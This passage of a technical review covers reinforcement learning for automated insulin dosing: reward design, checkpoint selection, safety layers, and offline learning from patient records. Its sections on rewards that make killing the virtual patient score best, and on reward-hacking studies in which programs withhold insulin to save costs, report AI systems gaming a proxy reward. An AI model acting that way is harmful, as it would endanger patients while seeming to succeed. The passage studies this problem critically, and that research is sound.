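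The policy's response to unannounced meals is stronger evidence of learning. Its insulin delivery peaked about 30 minutes after a meal, compared with about 60 for PID, and it gave most of its insulin for the meal within an hour. It had evidently learned to recognise the start of a rise in glucose and to act before the rise was large. In simulation, a steep early rise nearly always means food, but a person's glucose can also climb from stress or illness, when a fast, meal-sized dose might be wrong.

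PID was a reasonable baseline, since the researchers tuned it separately for each patient to minimise the same risk score. But it lacked the correction for insulin already delivered that the MiniMed 670G uses, while the learned policy received four hours of past doses as input. The printed PID formula also uses the absolute size of the last change in glucose, so a fast fall would count the same as a fast rise. This is probably a misprint, but anyone repeating the comparison would need to check the code. The study did not include a model predictive controller.

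### Why the program may prefer a dead patient

Because the Magni reward is never positive, a program trained on it alone can score higher by killing the virtual patient, which ends the run, than by keeping the patient alive. Suppose a poor early policy holds glucose at 40 mg/dl. Each reading then scores about −84, and with a discount factor of γ = 0.99 an endless series of them is worth about −8,400. If the program instead gives more insulin and pushes glucose below 10 mg/dl within half an hour, the run stops after six more readings, none worse than about −400. The total is at worst about −2,400, so the fatal overdose has the higher value.

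The penalty of 100,000 for extreme glucose reverses this. Half an hour before the failure, the discounted penalty is about 94,000, far more than any loss the program could avoid by ending the run. A day before, it is about 5,500, so it mainly affects doses given within a day of the failure. That is long enough, because a single overdose does its damage within hours. On six simulated patients, Fox and colleagues found that the penalty cut catastrophic failures from 4.2% of test runs to 0.2%.

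When they later adapted trained policies to new patients, they dropped the penalty and added 100 to every reward instead. Each reading between about 36 and 570 mg/dl then scores above zero, so a longer run is usually worth more. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Hybrid Control Policy for Artificial Pancreas via Ensemble Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also reward survival. They give 1 point for each reading between 100 and 140 mg/dl and smaller amounts on either side, so much smaller penalties are enough: 20 for a run that ends low and 10 for one that ends high. (Their printed formula gives a continuous curve only if its two coefficients are divided by 100.)

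### Unstable learning and the choice of checkpoint

Learning is still unstable with the penalty. The critic's estimates depend on other estimates, so an error about one state can spread to the states that lead to it, and the actor learns to favor doses that the critic overvalues. Fox and colleagues show a virtual adult whose results improve on average over training but collapse several times, so a policy that was safe after one round could be dangerous after the next.

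The results therefore depend heavily on which saved version, or checkpoint, the researchers test. They tried three ways of choosing:

- With the policy from the last round, almost half of the test runs ended in catastrophic failure.
- With the policy that had the lowest risk over ten validation days, nearly a fifth did.
- When they first discarded every policy that had let glucose fall below 30 mg/dl in validation, and then took the lowest risk, 0.07% did.

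The training was the same in all three cases. Most of the safety in the published figures comes from the filter, which tests each candidate policy by using it to dose a simulated patient for ten days and checking for dangerous results.

Even a long test can miss rare failures. A version adapted from other patients failed in 20 of 9,000 ten-day runs, or 0.22%, yet the first five test seeds covered more than 12 years of simulated data without a failure. At the 0.22% rate, a single user would have a failure about once in 12 years, and 1,000 users would have about 80 a year in total. Real people would prevent many of these by eating sugar. Changing the meals and sensor noise each time the training simulation restarted reduced failures on seven difficult patients from 2.05% to 0.15%.

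Emerson and colleagues got a much worse result from a close copy of the method. Their online learner failed in 13.3% of test runs, ranging from 6.6% for adults to 20% for children, and kept glucose in range only 34.9% of the time. They tested the policy from the end of training and argued that this is closer to real use, where a program would keep adapting to its user. Picking a checkpoint would be legitimate if a clinic froze a good policy, but the clinic would still need a safe way to test the candidates.

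Their test was also harsher because it counted glucose above 1,000 mg/dl as a failure and set the lower limit at 10 rather than 5. They state that each algorithm trained on 100,000 samples, about 208 days. If that includes the online learner, it had roughly a thirtieth of the training that Fox and colleagues used. Fox and colleagues' own policies still failed in more than 17% of runs when training stopped short of 50 rounds, or 1,000 days. The 13.3% is therefore a fair warning about using an unselected, undertrained policy, but a poor estimate of how the method performs after full training and careful selection.

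### Training time in patient years

Simulated days are quick to run, so researchers can use thousands of them for each patient. Emerson and colleagues calculated that training the method of Fox and colleagues would take 7,000 days of patient time, or more than 19 years. They put the figure at 1,530 days, or more than four years, for the system described in *Basal Glucose Control in Type 1 Diabetes using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2020).

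Fox and colleagues report needing 16.5 years per patient, or 300 rounds of 20 days. The higher figure probably adds the 1,000 days of fine-tuning in the version that starts from another patient's policy. Neither figure includes the ten validation days after each round, 3,000 days in total, when a real patient would have received doses from every intermediate policy, including the worst ones. The total for Zhu and colleagues overstates the burden on any one person, because their program trained for 1,500 days on an average virtual patient and only 30 on the individual.

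Emerson and colleagues argue that it would be unethical to let a learning program control someone's glucose for years with no guarantee of safety. Faster learning would weaken this objection but not remove it, because a program that starts untrained gives some of its worst doses in the first weeks. Researchers would also have to make those weeks safe.

### Making the early doses safer

In *A Blood Glucose Control Framework Based on Reinforcement Learning*, Lim, Lee and colleagues (2021) object that earlier methods needed many training runs, including ones that ended in failure. In their system, an established type of controller, PID, guides the early doses, and the learned policy takes over a growing share of them. This protects the patient at first, but the program learns mainly about the situations a PID controller produces and may face different ones when it controls the doses itself.

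Another option is to start from another patient's policy. Fox and colleagues trained separate policies on one child, one adolescent and one adult, then adapted each to others in the same age group. With no data from the new patient, the transferred policy beat PID's median risk in about 40% of runs. After 200 days of personal training, it did so in 60%. But the failure rate rose from zero to 0.5% after the first 100 days, then settled at 0.22%. The researchers suggest that personal training may have made the policy dose too aggressively, so an early improvement in performance does not guarantee safety.

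Zhu and colleagues also began with a general policy, but gave it few choices. A standard calculator sets the meal boluses, and every five minutes the policy chooses one of five basal rates: zero, half the usual rate, the usual rate, one and a half times the usual rate, or double. During personal training, a fixed rule also stops basal insulin whenever glucose is below 80 mg/dl.

A cap of this kind limits the damage a bad choice can do. For the average virtual adult, who uses about 42.5 units a day, basal insulin would be roughly 0.5 units an hour if it makes up 30% of the total. A needless hour at double the rate would then add half a unit and lower glucose by about 20 mg/dl. But a program with this cap can do little about a missed meal bolus. Lv and colleagues allow up to ten times the basal rate, which makes larger corrections possible but also larger overdoses.

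The cap may be especially important for Zhu and colleagues because their program gives little weight to later rewards. They set the discount factor γ to 0.9 with five-minute steps, so a reward one hour ahead keeps 28% of its weight, two hours ahead 8%, and four hours ahead less than 1%. Insulin works for hours, but a low three hours after the dose that caused it has little effect on which dose the program learns to give.

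They also tested a dual-hormone pump, which can give glucagon to raise glucose as well as insulin to lower it. With this pump, the program has a sixth option, a small fixed dose of glucagon, with a limit of 1 mg a day. They compared both versions with a pump with a fixed basal rate that switches off when glucose is low. They tested all three on simulated patients whose insulin sensitivity varied and who misjudged their carbohydrates by −30% to +10%, which is more realistic than the exact counts in many studies.

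| | Fixed rate with low-glucose suspension | Learned, insulin only | Learned, insulin and glucagon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults, time in range | 77.6% | 80.9% | 85.6% |
| Adults, time below range | 2.9% | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| Adolescents, time in range | 55.5% | 65.9% | 78.8% |
| Adolescents, time below range | 6.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% |

Adding glucagon raised time in range by more than learned basal dosing did. This makes sense, because a pump that can raise glucose can correct its own insulin overdoses, so it can dose insulin more aggressively. But the study didn't compare either version with a PID or predictive controller, so the table can't show that reinforcement learning was the best way to use either pump.

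Lv and colleagues took a different approach to unfamiliar situations: they train several versions of the policy at once and use their disagreement as a warning. The final dose is an average of the learned dose and the dose from a model predictive controller:

dose = (learned dose · V_mpc + MPC dose · V_learned) / (V_mpc + V_learned)

V_learned is large when the versions disagree or are individually uncertain, and V_mpc is a constant the researchers chose. Suppose the learned dose is 3 units and the predictive controller's dose is 1. If the two values of V are equal, the patient gets 2 units. If V_learned is nine times as large, the patient gets 1.2. Lv and colleagues report more time in range and fewer lows than with either the predictive controller or soft actor-critic alone. Another form of the method learns from many patients so that it can adapt to a new one with little data. The versions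 share part of one network and the same training data, so in a situation missing from that data, such as an infection, they could all agree on a wrong dose.

Safe reinforcement learning usually searches for the best policy that keeps total harm within a set limit, but the policy may stay within that limit only for the patients it trained on. The more recent *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* tests such policies on unfamiliar patients and adds a "shield" at the time of use. The shield blocks unsafe actions using a separate model's forecast of the patient's glucose. Its protection depends on that forecast being right for the new patient, a difficulty that model predictive controllers also face.

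### When the reward measures the wrong thing

These safeguards help a program pursue its reward safely, but the reward itself may be wrong. Even the choice between sensible rewards can affect results. Zhu and colleagues tried four rewards for the same virtual adult, and time in range during training varied from 75% to 93%. They kept the best one, which a doctor could have found only by repeating the whole training four times.

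AI safety researchers have used the glucose task to study a worse problem called reward hacking, in which a program scores highly on the reward it was given (the proxy) but badly on what its designers wanted (the true reward). In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained networks of different sizes with soft actor-critic on the simulator of Fox and colleagues. Their proxy was based on glucose risk. Their true reward was based on the combined cost of insulin and hospital visits, which a patient with little money would want to minimize.

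Larger networks achieved lower risk but used more insulin. With insulin at $0.32 a unit and an emergency visit for low glucose at $1,350, Pan and colleagues calculated that treatment by the larger network cost more overall. At those prices, avoiding one visit pays for about 4,200 units, or roughly 100 days of insulin for the average virtual adult, so the larger networks must have prevented few visits for the extra insulin they used. The higher cost is a real but mild drawback, because the patient's glucose was better controlled and the calculation leaves out the later cost of eye and kidney disease. Fox and colleagues had already pointed out that their reward does not account for the cost of insulin and might encourage excess use.

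*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) swapped the roles of the proxy and the true reward, and the result was far more harmful. Its proxy favours saving money on insulin, while the true reward is the patient's health. The paper starts from a "base" policy that behaves sensibly, and calls a reward a proxy only if it correlates with the true reward under that policy. Reward hacking occurs when training on the proxy makes the true reward lower than it was under the base policy.

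The base policy had a health score of −72,600, where values closer to zero are better. A program trained only on the proxy scored −599,000, about eight times worse, while one trained directly on the health score got −43,400. The proxy had seemed reasonable within the range of ordinary treatment, but the program trained on it left that range by withholding insulin.

Laidlaw and colleagues then penalised the program for straying from the base policy, and the results depended heavily on how they measured the distance. When they compared the doses that the two policies would give in the same state, the best score was −73,400, slightly worse than the base policy. Comparing how often the two policies reach each combination of state and dose gave −47,600, close to the score from training on health itself. A slightly smaller dose every five minutes seems harmless at each step, but over many hours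 it raises glucose far above the healthy range, and only the second measure takes that change in the patient's state into account.

This result is relevant to offline learning because several offline algorithms also keep the learned policy close to recorded doses. They do so because the record contains little information about other doses. The problem in this study was instead a faulty reward, which a program can pursue even when it learns from a perfect record. Laidlaw and colleagues left to future work whether offline algorithms would prevent reward hacking.

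Later studies keep cost as the proxy and health as the true reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) applies robust optimisation, which aims for a policy that holds up in the worst case. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, try to correct the reward itself:

new reward = proxy reward + learned correction

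One method trains a policy on the current reward and pairs its runs with those of a trusted reference policy. A person judges which run in each pair is better. If the reward ranked a pair wrongly, the method first tries to lower the worse run's score rather than raise the better run's, on the assumption that most faulty rewards score bad behaviour too highly. It then trains a new policy and repeats the comparison. Across a set of reward-hacking tests, the method matched or beat the alternatives and needed far fewer comparisons.

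Learning from preferences is attractive for insulin dosing because a doctor may find it easier to say which of two glucose traces is worse than to write a formula that scores them. However, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues generated the preferences in their experiments with a statistical model, and no doctor took part. Their method also has to run each flawed policy to produce the traces for comparison, so a real patient would be exposed to the policy's dosing mistakes before anyone could correct the reward.

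## First attempts to learn doses from patient records

Learning insulin doses by trial and error on real patients is too slow and too dangerous. Several groups have instead tried to learn from the many past doses, and the glucose levels that followed, already recorded by clinics, hospitals and insulin pumps. Their data range from clinic visits three months apart to hourly pump totals.

### A table of doses for clinic visits

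*A Reinforcement Learning–Based Method for Management of Type 1 Diabetes* (Oroojeni Mohammad Javad, Agboola and colleagues, 2019) used the records of 87 patients at Massachusetts General Hospital from 2003 to 2013. The patients saw their doctors about every three months. At each visit, the program had to choose a daily dose of Lantus, a long-acting basal insulin that people usually inject once a day.

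The state consisted of the patient's HbA1c, body mass index (BMI), exercise and drinking. HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over roughly the past three months, had three bands (up to 7%, 7 to 9%, and above 9%). BMI had 17 narrow steps, exercise was recorded as at least twice a week or less often, and drinking had three levels. The program chose among six dose ranges, the lowest 6 to 14 units and the highest 50 to 100. The reward depended on how the resulting HbA1c compared with the target.

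This is the simplest form of Q-learning, which uses a table with one value for each combination of state and dose range. With 3 × 17 × 2 × 3 = 306 states and six dose ranges, the table has 1,836 entries. At four visits a year for ten years, 87 patients make at most about 3,500 visits, or fewer than two per entry. Visits are also concentrated in a few states, and the study's 60 test patients occupied only 28 of the 306. Because doctors also seldom give very different doses to similar patients, many entries probably had no data.

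A plain table can't fill these gaps from neighbouring entries, because it treats a BMI of 24.9 and one of 25.1 as unrelated. An entry without data keeps its starting value, which the paper describes as arbitrary. If that value is zero and the doses doctors prescribed all have negative values, the program will rank an untried dose above them.

Rewarding HbA1c alone is also risky. It reflects average glucose, so the reward gives a program no incentive to avoid lows. Someone who spends half the time at 50 mg/dl and half at 250 has the same average as someone who stays at 150.

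Another problem is that the program was trained with an "ε-greedy" rule, which usually takes the dose with the highest value so far but picks one at random with a small probability ε. This works in a simulator, where the virtual patient responds to any dose, but it has no clear meaning with a fixed record. If a doctor prescribed 20 units in March and the program randomly picks 45, the record doesn't show what the patient's HbA1c would have been in June on that dose. The program could look for another visit with the same state and a dose near 45, but there may be none. It could also use the result of the 20 units as the result of the 45, but that would be wrong.

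The paper doesn't explain how this was handled. Q-learning doesn't need random choices here anyway, because its update works on any recorded step, whoever chose the dose. The more recent *Personalized Type 1 Diabetes Management* trains its program in a simulation, where exploration makes sense but the results depend on the simulation.

### Agreement with doctors as a yardstick

To test the program, Oroojeni Mohammad Javad and colleagues compared its recommendations with the doses doctors had prescribed for 60 other patients. The prescribed dose fell within the recommended range in 53 cases, or 88%.

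The score of 53 matches out of 60 is somewhat too high because it includes seven cases in which the prescription was exactly at the upper limit of the range, which the paper's own definition excludes. For example, the paper counts 15 units as a match for a range that includes only doses below 15 units. Without these seven cases, the score is 46 out of 60, or 77%.

The printed results are also inconsistent. A Q-table normally gives one best range per state, but some patients in the same state received different recommendations. For example, two patients had identical entries for all four facts and the same prescription of 50 units, but the program recommended 50 to 100 units for one and 30 to 40 for the other.

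A simple rule would have matched just as many prescriptions:

- Give 50 to 100 units if HbA1c is above 9%.
- Otherwise, give 20 to 29 units to anyone who is inactive, drinks heavily or has a BMI of 25 or more.
- Give everyone else 6 to 14 units.

The rule also matches 46 of the 60 prescriptions. The comparison favours it, because the rule was fitted to the same cases it is scored on. But it uses no information about what happened to patients after a dose, so a similar score is no evidence that a program has learned which doses work.

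Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that patients would do better. Reinforcement learning is meant to find better doses than those in the record, so a successful program would choose different doses from the doctors wherever they had chosen badly. Scoring by agreement counts those improvements as errors and rewards the program for copying doctors' mistakes. There was probably room for improvement, because 54 of the 60 test patients had an HbA1c above 7%. This doesn't prove that the new prescriptions were wrong, since HbA1c reflects the months before the visit. Oroojeni Mohammad Javad and colleagues conclude that their algorithm can recommend doses "to achieve adequate glycemic control", but they didn't measure anyone's glucose control on the recommended doses.

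Agreement with doctors' doses is still useful as a check for gross errors. If doctors gave 10 units and a program recommended 60, nobody should use it without a very good explanation. Later work still reports agreement. For example, *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* gives an average difference of 1.10 units between its program's doses and clinicians', among other measures. *Smart Imitator* treats clinicians' decisions as imperfect examples to learn from, which seems a better starting point than treating them as the right answers.

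### A patient model learned from hospital records

A program can explore different doses if it has a model that responds to them. Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Electronic health records based reinforcement learning for treatment optimizing*, took this approach for people recovering from diabetic ketoacidosis, an emergency that a severe lack of insulin can cause. According to Emerson and colleagues, the method first learns a model of how glucose behaves in these patients. A Q-learning program then learns by trial and error on this model, choosing a basal dose every three hours over 24 hours.

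In model-based reinforcement learning, a model predicts a patient's next state from the current state and the dose. It makes much better use of a small dataset than a lookup table does, because it can generalise from one patient to similar ones.

Q-learning uses the model's predictions for all doses without accounting for how reliable they are. The UVA/Padova equations have physiology built in, so more insulin always increases glucose uptake. A model learned only from records contains only the patterns in those records, so its predictions for unusual doses are unreliable. Because Q-learning chooses the doses with the best predicted results, it tends to choose doses whose results the model overestimates. Testing the finished policy on the same model would miss these errors.

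Hospital records can also mislead a model about ordinary doses. Suppose each unit of insulin lowers glucose by 30 mg/dl in some patients but by only 10 mg/dl in others, perhaps because they have an infection. Doctors can tell the two groups apart and give 3 units to the first and 9 to the second, so glucose falls by 90 mg/dl in both.

If the record omits what the doctors noticed, 3 units and 9 units appear to have the same effect. The program could then give 9 units to a patient who needs 3, and that patient's glucose would fall from 300 to a life-threatening 30. This is an example of confounding, where something missing from the data influences both the choice of treatment and the result.

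### V-learning and hourly injections

Data from sensors and pumps allow much more frequent decisions. *Estimating Dynamic Treatment Regimes in Mobile Health Using V-learning* (Luckett, Laber and colleagues, 2016) presents a method for such data, in which a few patients each contribute many measurements. The resulting program decides once an hour whether the patient should inject insulin, but not how much.

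In Q-learning, a complicated Q-function produces a policy that nobody can read. V-learning starts with a simple family of policies and looks for the best one in it. Each policy gives a probability of injecting:

P(inject) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β₁·s₁ + β₂·s₂ + …)))

Here s₁, s₂ and so on are measurements such as recent glucose, food and activity, and the β values are weights. A doctor can see from the weights which measurements make an injection more likely.

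To estimate how well such a policy would do, the method reweights the record. Each recorded hour gets the weight:

weight = probability of the recorded choice under the new policy / its probability under the behaviour policy

Suppose patients in some state injected 30% of the time and the new policy would inject 90% of the time. Hours with an injection then get a weight of 0.9/0.3 = 3, and hours without one get 0.1/0.7 = 0.14. The method fits a value function V so that the weighted average of r + γ·V(s′) − V(s) is zero across all kinds of state. It then adjusts the β values to find the policy with the highest estimated value.

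Luckett and colleagues tested V-learning on simulated patients, using a scale from −6 (worst) to 0 (best). With 50 patients followed for a day, the recorded doses scored −2.26 on average. V-learning scored −1.61 with its most flexible version of V but −2.55 with the simplest, which was worse than the recorded doses. A form of Q-learning scored −3.37. Scores varied widely between repetitions.

The doses recorded in this test were also easy to learn from and improve on. The simulated patients injected at random in 30% of hours, regardless of their glucose, so no dose depended on information missing from the record. Real patients choose their doses much more carefully.

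### Hourly doses for six people

In *Statistically Efficient Advantage Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning in Infinite Horizons* (2022), Shi, Luo and colleagues used real sensor and pump data from OhioT1DM, a public dataset that then covered six people with type 1 diabetes for eight weeks each. They divided the data into hours and treated each day as a separate trajectory, which gave 279 trajectories and about 7,000 hourly decisions.

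The state consists of 15 numbers covering the past four hours. They are the average glucose, estimated meal carbohydrate and exercise intensity for each hour, plus the insulin given in each of the first three hours. Unlike most of the simulation studies, this study gives the program some information about exercise, but the program makes only one decision an hour, which limits how it can respond.

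The reward is zero when average glucose in the next hour is between 80 and 140 mg/dl. Outside that range it is:

- −(80 − g)²/30 when glucose g is below 80
- −(g − 140)^1.35/30 when it is above 140

An hour at 70 mg/dL is penalized 3.3 points and an hour at 180 is penalized 4.9, so mild lows count for less than mild highs. On the Magni scale, by contrast, 70 is about seven times as bad as 180. A short low can also go unpenalized because readings are averaged over the hour. For example, 20 minutes at 60 and 40 minutes at 100 average 87, which carries no penalty.

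Emerson and colleagues describe the program's doses as basal insulin, but the paper's appendix doesn't support that. It defines the action by the amount of insulin injected in the hour, without restricting it to basal, and sorts it into five levels: none, up to 4 units, 4 to 8, 8 to 12, and more than 12. A typical adult's basal rate is about 1 unit an hour, so nearly all basal doses would fall into the second level, where the program could hardly distinguish them, and the higher levels make sense only for boluses.

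The dose levels are also too coarse to use as prescriptions. The program treats 0.1 units and 4 units as the same dose, but their effects on blood glucose differ by about 156 mg/dl for the average virtual adult, whose correction factor is 40 mg/dl per unit.

**The advantage-learning idea.** To pick a dose, a program doesn't need to know how good the next few hours will be, only which dose would make them better. Someone at 300 mg/dl faces several bad hours whatever happens. If the Q-value is −200 with no insulin and −190 with a small dose, all that matters is the difference of 10. An error of 20 in either value can reverse the choice. Shi and colleagues therefore estimate the difference directly:

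contrast(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a₀)

Here a₀ is a reference dose, ideally the most common one in the record because it has the most data. The method begins with an ordinary Q-function, learned from part of the data, and corrects it with what happened in the rest. Leaving out a further term that corrects errors in later steps, the corrected value for dose a is:

Q(s, a) + (1/p) · [r + γ·max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

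The second part applies only when the patient received dose a, and p is the probability of that dose in that state. A neural network then learns to predict the corrected contrasts from the state.

Suppose the first estimate is −60, the true value is −50, and patients took this dose 20% of the time. When they took it, the error of 10 is divided by 0.2, which gives a correction of 50 and a corrected value of −10. When they didn't, the estimate stays at −60. The average is 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × (−60) = −50, the true value, even though the first estimate was wrong.

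The correction adds noise, particularly for rare doses. If patients took the dose only 1% of the time, a single instance would produce a corrected value of +940, which is impossible when rewards are never positive. If they never took it, the records contain no data for making the correction.

Shi and colleagues prove that estimating the contrast can take much less data than estimating the Q-function when the contrast is smoother. In the worst case, the error in the estimated Q-function shrinks in proportion to n^(−p/(2p+d)), where n is the number of observations, d is the number of measurements in the state, and p now stands for smoothness (roughly, how many times the function can be differentiated). With d = 15 and p = 2, halving the error takes about 720 times as much data. If the contrast has p = 4, which is possible, halving its error takes about 54 times as much. Even 54 times the Ohio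 data would mean several hundred people followed for eight weeks. The proof also describes what happens as the data grow without limit, and Shi and colleagues warn that the method may be noisier than Q-learning on small datasets.

On the Ohio data, the method did significantly better in most cases than six other learning algorithms. No patient used any of the policies, so the scores were estimated from held-out records using a technique called fitted Q-evaluation. The comparison also left out the six patients' own dosing, so it can't show whether the best policy would have done better than they did.

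**How much history to include.** Shi (2025), in *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning*, returned to the same six people to check the choice of four hours of history. Shi used two statistical tests to check whether older data still helped to predict what came next, with a p-value below 0.05 counting as evidence that the state needed more history. For each length of history, Shi also trained a policy on three patients, estimated its return on the other three, and averaged the estimates over all such splits.

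| Hours of history | p-value, newer test | p-value, older test | Estimated return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −90.82 |
| 2 | 0.010 | 0.001 | −57.53 |
| 3 | 0.030 | 0.003 | −63.77 |
| 4 | 0.240 | 0.097 | −52.57 |
| 5 | 0.243 | 0.084 | −56.23 |
| 8 | 0.485 | 0.069 | −54.85 |
| 10 | 0.338 | 0.103 | −59.59 |

A one-hour window is clearly too short, and a four-hour window, which Fox et al. and Emerson et al. also used, has the best return. But the returns are noisy: three hours does worse than two, and eight does almost as well as four. A high p-value means only that data from six people showed no clear need for a longer window, which doesn't prove that four hours is enough.

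### Unrecorded reasons and untried doses

Luckett and colleagues state the conditions a record must meet for this kind of learning to work, of which strong ignorability and positivity matter most here. Strong ignorability means that the recorded state includes everything that influenced both the dose and its result. Positivity means that every dose has at least some minimum chance of being chosen in every state.

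Both conditions hold by design in a micro-randomised trial, where a device repeatedly picks each patient's treatment at random with known probabilities. With insulin, such a trial could only randomise patients among safe doses. Neither condition is likely to hold in ordinary diabetes records.

An unlogged meal can hide the reason for a dose. Suppose someone with a glucose of 150 mg/dl takes 5 units for a snack, forgets to log the snack, and is at 150 again three hours later. The record appears to show that 5 units without food do nothing. If each unit lowers this person's glucose by 40 mg/dl, 5 units without food would be enough to lower it by 200 mg/dl, which could be fatal.

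The model that Luckett and colleagues used to simulate patients may show this effect. They based it on a linear model fitted to real data from young people with type 1 diabetes, whose food records came from phone interviews. In the simulation, an injection lowers glucose by only 2 mg/dl in the first hour and about 4 more in the second, though a single unit should lower it by far more. The most likely explanation is that people usually inject when they eat, so the rise from poorly recorded food hides much of the fall from insulin.

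Clinic records have similar gaps. Oroojeni Mohammad Javad and colleagues acknowledge that diet, stress and whether patients took their medication seldom appear in the notes. If patients prescribed 40 units often take 20, 40 units will seem less effective than it is, and a new patient who follows the prescription exactly could develop low blood sugar. The patient state they use also leaves out mealtime insulin. A high HbA1c may result from too little insulin with meals, in which case raising the Lantus dose would add insulin overnight, when the patient may not need it.

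The researchers chose the state variables by checking which ones correlated with HbA1c. To deal with confounding, they would also have needed the variables that influenced the doctor's choice of dose. More records with the same gaps wouldn't help, because they would make the estimates more precise without removing the bias.

Positivity fails because people avoid doses they know to be dangerous. Hardly anyone injects 12 units of insulin without eating when their glucose is 70 mg/dl, so the records contain almost no examples of the result. A program can therefore learn less about which doses to avoid when the patients and doctors were more careful.

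When Shi and colleagues tested their method on a video game, some of the algorithms got worse with longer training. The researchers suspected that the record contained too few examples of certain moves. They point to algorithms that lower the estimated value of unfamiliar actions. This can make a program less likely to choose a dose that nobody has tried, but it doesn't help with the unlogged snack, where the dose is familiar and the record of its effect is misleading.

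## Why hourly or slower dosing misses meals and exercise

The programs that learned from patient records all choose doses at least an hour apart. Shi and colleagues' program chooses a dose every hour, Li and colleagues' every three hours, and Oroojeni Mohammad Javad and colleagues' at clinic visits about three months apart. Emerson and colleagues object that these intervals are too long to manage the short-term glucose changes that come with meals and exercise. Published timings for the effects of food, exercise and insulin support this objection. It matters much less for long-acting basal doses, which aren't meant to correct for meals, and short intervals also cause problems.

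### Three time scales

The decision interval is easy to confuse with the history window and the horizon. The history window is the stretch of past readings and doses that the policy receives as input. The horizon is how far ahead rewards still have much effect on what the policy learns.

Fox et al. and Shi et al. both used four hours of history, but Fox's program chose a dose every five minutes and Shi's chose one every hour. A long history can't make up for a long interval between decisions. If glucose starts to drop at 10:05, a policy that decides on the hour can't respond until 11:00, however much history it receives.

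The horizon depends on the discount factor γ. The weights on all future rewards add up to:

1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + … = 1/(1 − γ)

For γ = 0.99, the weights sum to 100. They fade gradually, and a reward 100 steps ahead still gets 37% of full weight, but the program behaves roughly as if it counted the next 100 rewards in full and ignored the rest. The time these 100 steps cover depends on the decision interval.

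| Decision interval | Horizon with γ = 0.99 | γ that discounts as fast as 0.99 every 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 5 hours | 0.994 |
| 5 minutes | 8 hours | 0.99 |
| 1 hour | 100 hours | 0.886 |
| 3 hours | 12.5 days | 0.696 |
| 1 day | 100 days | 0.055 |

If the step changes from five minutes to an hour and γ stays at 0.99, the program chooses doses less often and also optimizes over the next four days instead of the next eight hours.

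### How quickly glucose and insulin change

In most people with diabetes, glucose peaks one to two hours after the start of a meal, according to McGill and colleagues. *Greater postprandial glucose excursions and inadequate nutrient intake in youth* found an average time to peak of 89 minutes in young people with type 1 diabetes, or 77 minutes in those who also had coeliac disease. *Time to peak postprandial glucose levels in childhood-onset diabetic patients* (Suzuki, Kuwabara and colleagues, 2013) found an average of 96 minutes and a rise of 87 mg/dl over 266 sensor recordings, mostly from patients with type 1. The standard deviation was 57 minutes, so a peak at 40 minutes or two and a half hours was not unusual. Foods that raise glucose quickly tend to produce a peak within 60 to 90 minutes (*Super Bolus*).

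Exercise can lower glucose just as quickly. *Exercise in type 1 diabetes* (Zivkovic, Mitter and colleagues, 2026) analysed 428,058 sessions from 3,248 app users. Glucose fell by an average of 26 mg/dl during aerobic exercise such as running or cycling (about 0.7 mg/dl a minute), 22 mg/dl during walks and 9 mg/dl during strength training and similar exercise. The median session lasted between 34 and 45 minutes, depending on the type, so a whole workout can fit between two hourly dosing decisions.

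Exercise can also lower glucose for many hours afterward. In the same data, lows became more common about an hour after exercise began and again overnight, and for 24 hours average glucose stayed lower than on sedentary days. *Diabetes Mellitus and Long-Distance Running* reports that delayed lows occur 6 to 28 hours after vigorous exercise, because the muscles stay more sensitive to insulin and take up extra glucose to refill their stores. After endurance training, the risk of lows is higher between midnight and 4 a.m. (*Continuous Glucose Monitoring and Physical Activity*). Zivkovic and colleagues found little difference in overnight risk between exercise before and after 15:30, although their users were unusually active and may have been good at preventing lows.

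*Biotechnology Revolution Shaping the Future of Diabetes Management* gives these timings for common insulins:

| Insulin | Starts to lower glucose | Strongest effect | Lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aspart, lispro (rapid-acting) | 15 minutes | 1 hour | 2–4 hours |
| Glargine (long-acting) | 1.5–6 hours | No clear peak | 24 hours |
| Degludec (long-acting) | 0.5–1.5 hours | No clear peak | Over 42 hours |

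McGill and colleagues report slower action for rapid-acting insulin, which can take up to 30 minutes to have any measurable effect and stay in the body for up to five hours. Mealtime insulin is therefore still working if someone exercises within two or three hours of eating, as *Carbohydrate Intake in the Context of Exercise* points out.

A meal can start at any point between two decisions, so the average wait for the next decision is half the interval. That is 30 minutes for an hourly program and 90 minutes for a three-hourly one, and by 90 minutes glucose is typically near its peak. Rapid-acting insulin needs about another hour to peak, when the meal may no longer be raising glucose. The late dose does little to lower the high and may cause a low. If the user takes a meal bolus, most of the insulin arrives on time, and the program only has to correct errors in the bolus.

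### What an hourly average hides

Shi and colleagues' program receives the average glucose for each hour, which hides fast changes. Suppose glucose is steady at 130 mg/dl for the first 15 minutes of an hour, then climbs by 2 mg/dl a minute after a meal. It ends the hour at 220, but the average is only 164:

(15 × 130 + 45 × 175) / 60 = 164

An average of 164 is within the healthy range, while 220 and rising probably calls for more insulin.

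The opposite case is more dangerous. Glucose is steady at 120 for 20 minutes, then falls by 1.5 mg/dl a minute during a bike ride. It ends the hour at 60, but the average is 100:

(20 × 120 + 40 × 90) / 60 = 100

An average of 100 mg/dl looks ideal, and Shi and colleagues' reward would not penalize it. The Magni risk is about 38 at 60 mg/dl and 6 at 100 mg/dl. The slopes in both examples are about twice the average rates in the meal and exercise studies, so they are fast but realistic.

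Giving the policy the latest reading and its rate of change could fix the averaging without changing the interval, but the policy would still receive the reading of 60 late. A program with a five-minute interval could stop basal insulin ten minutes into the ride, with glucose at 105. The hourly program could not do so until 30 minutes later, with glucose at 60. If glucose kept falling at the same rate, it would be below 40 after another 15 minutes. The rider might need sugar either way, but the extra half hour would make the low easier to prevent.

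### Forcing records onto a regular grid

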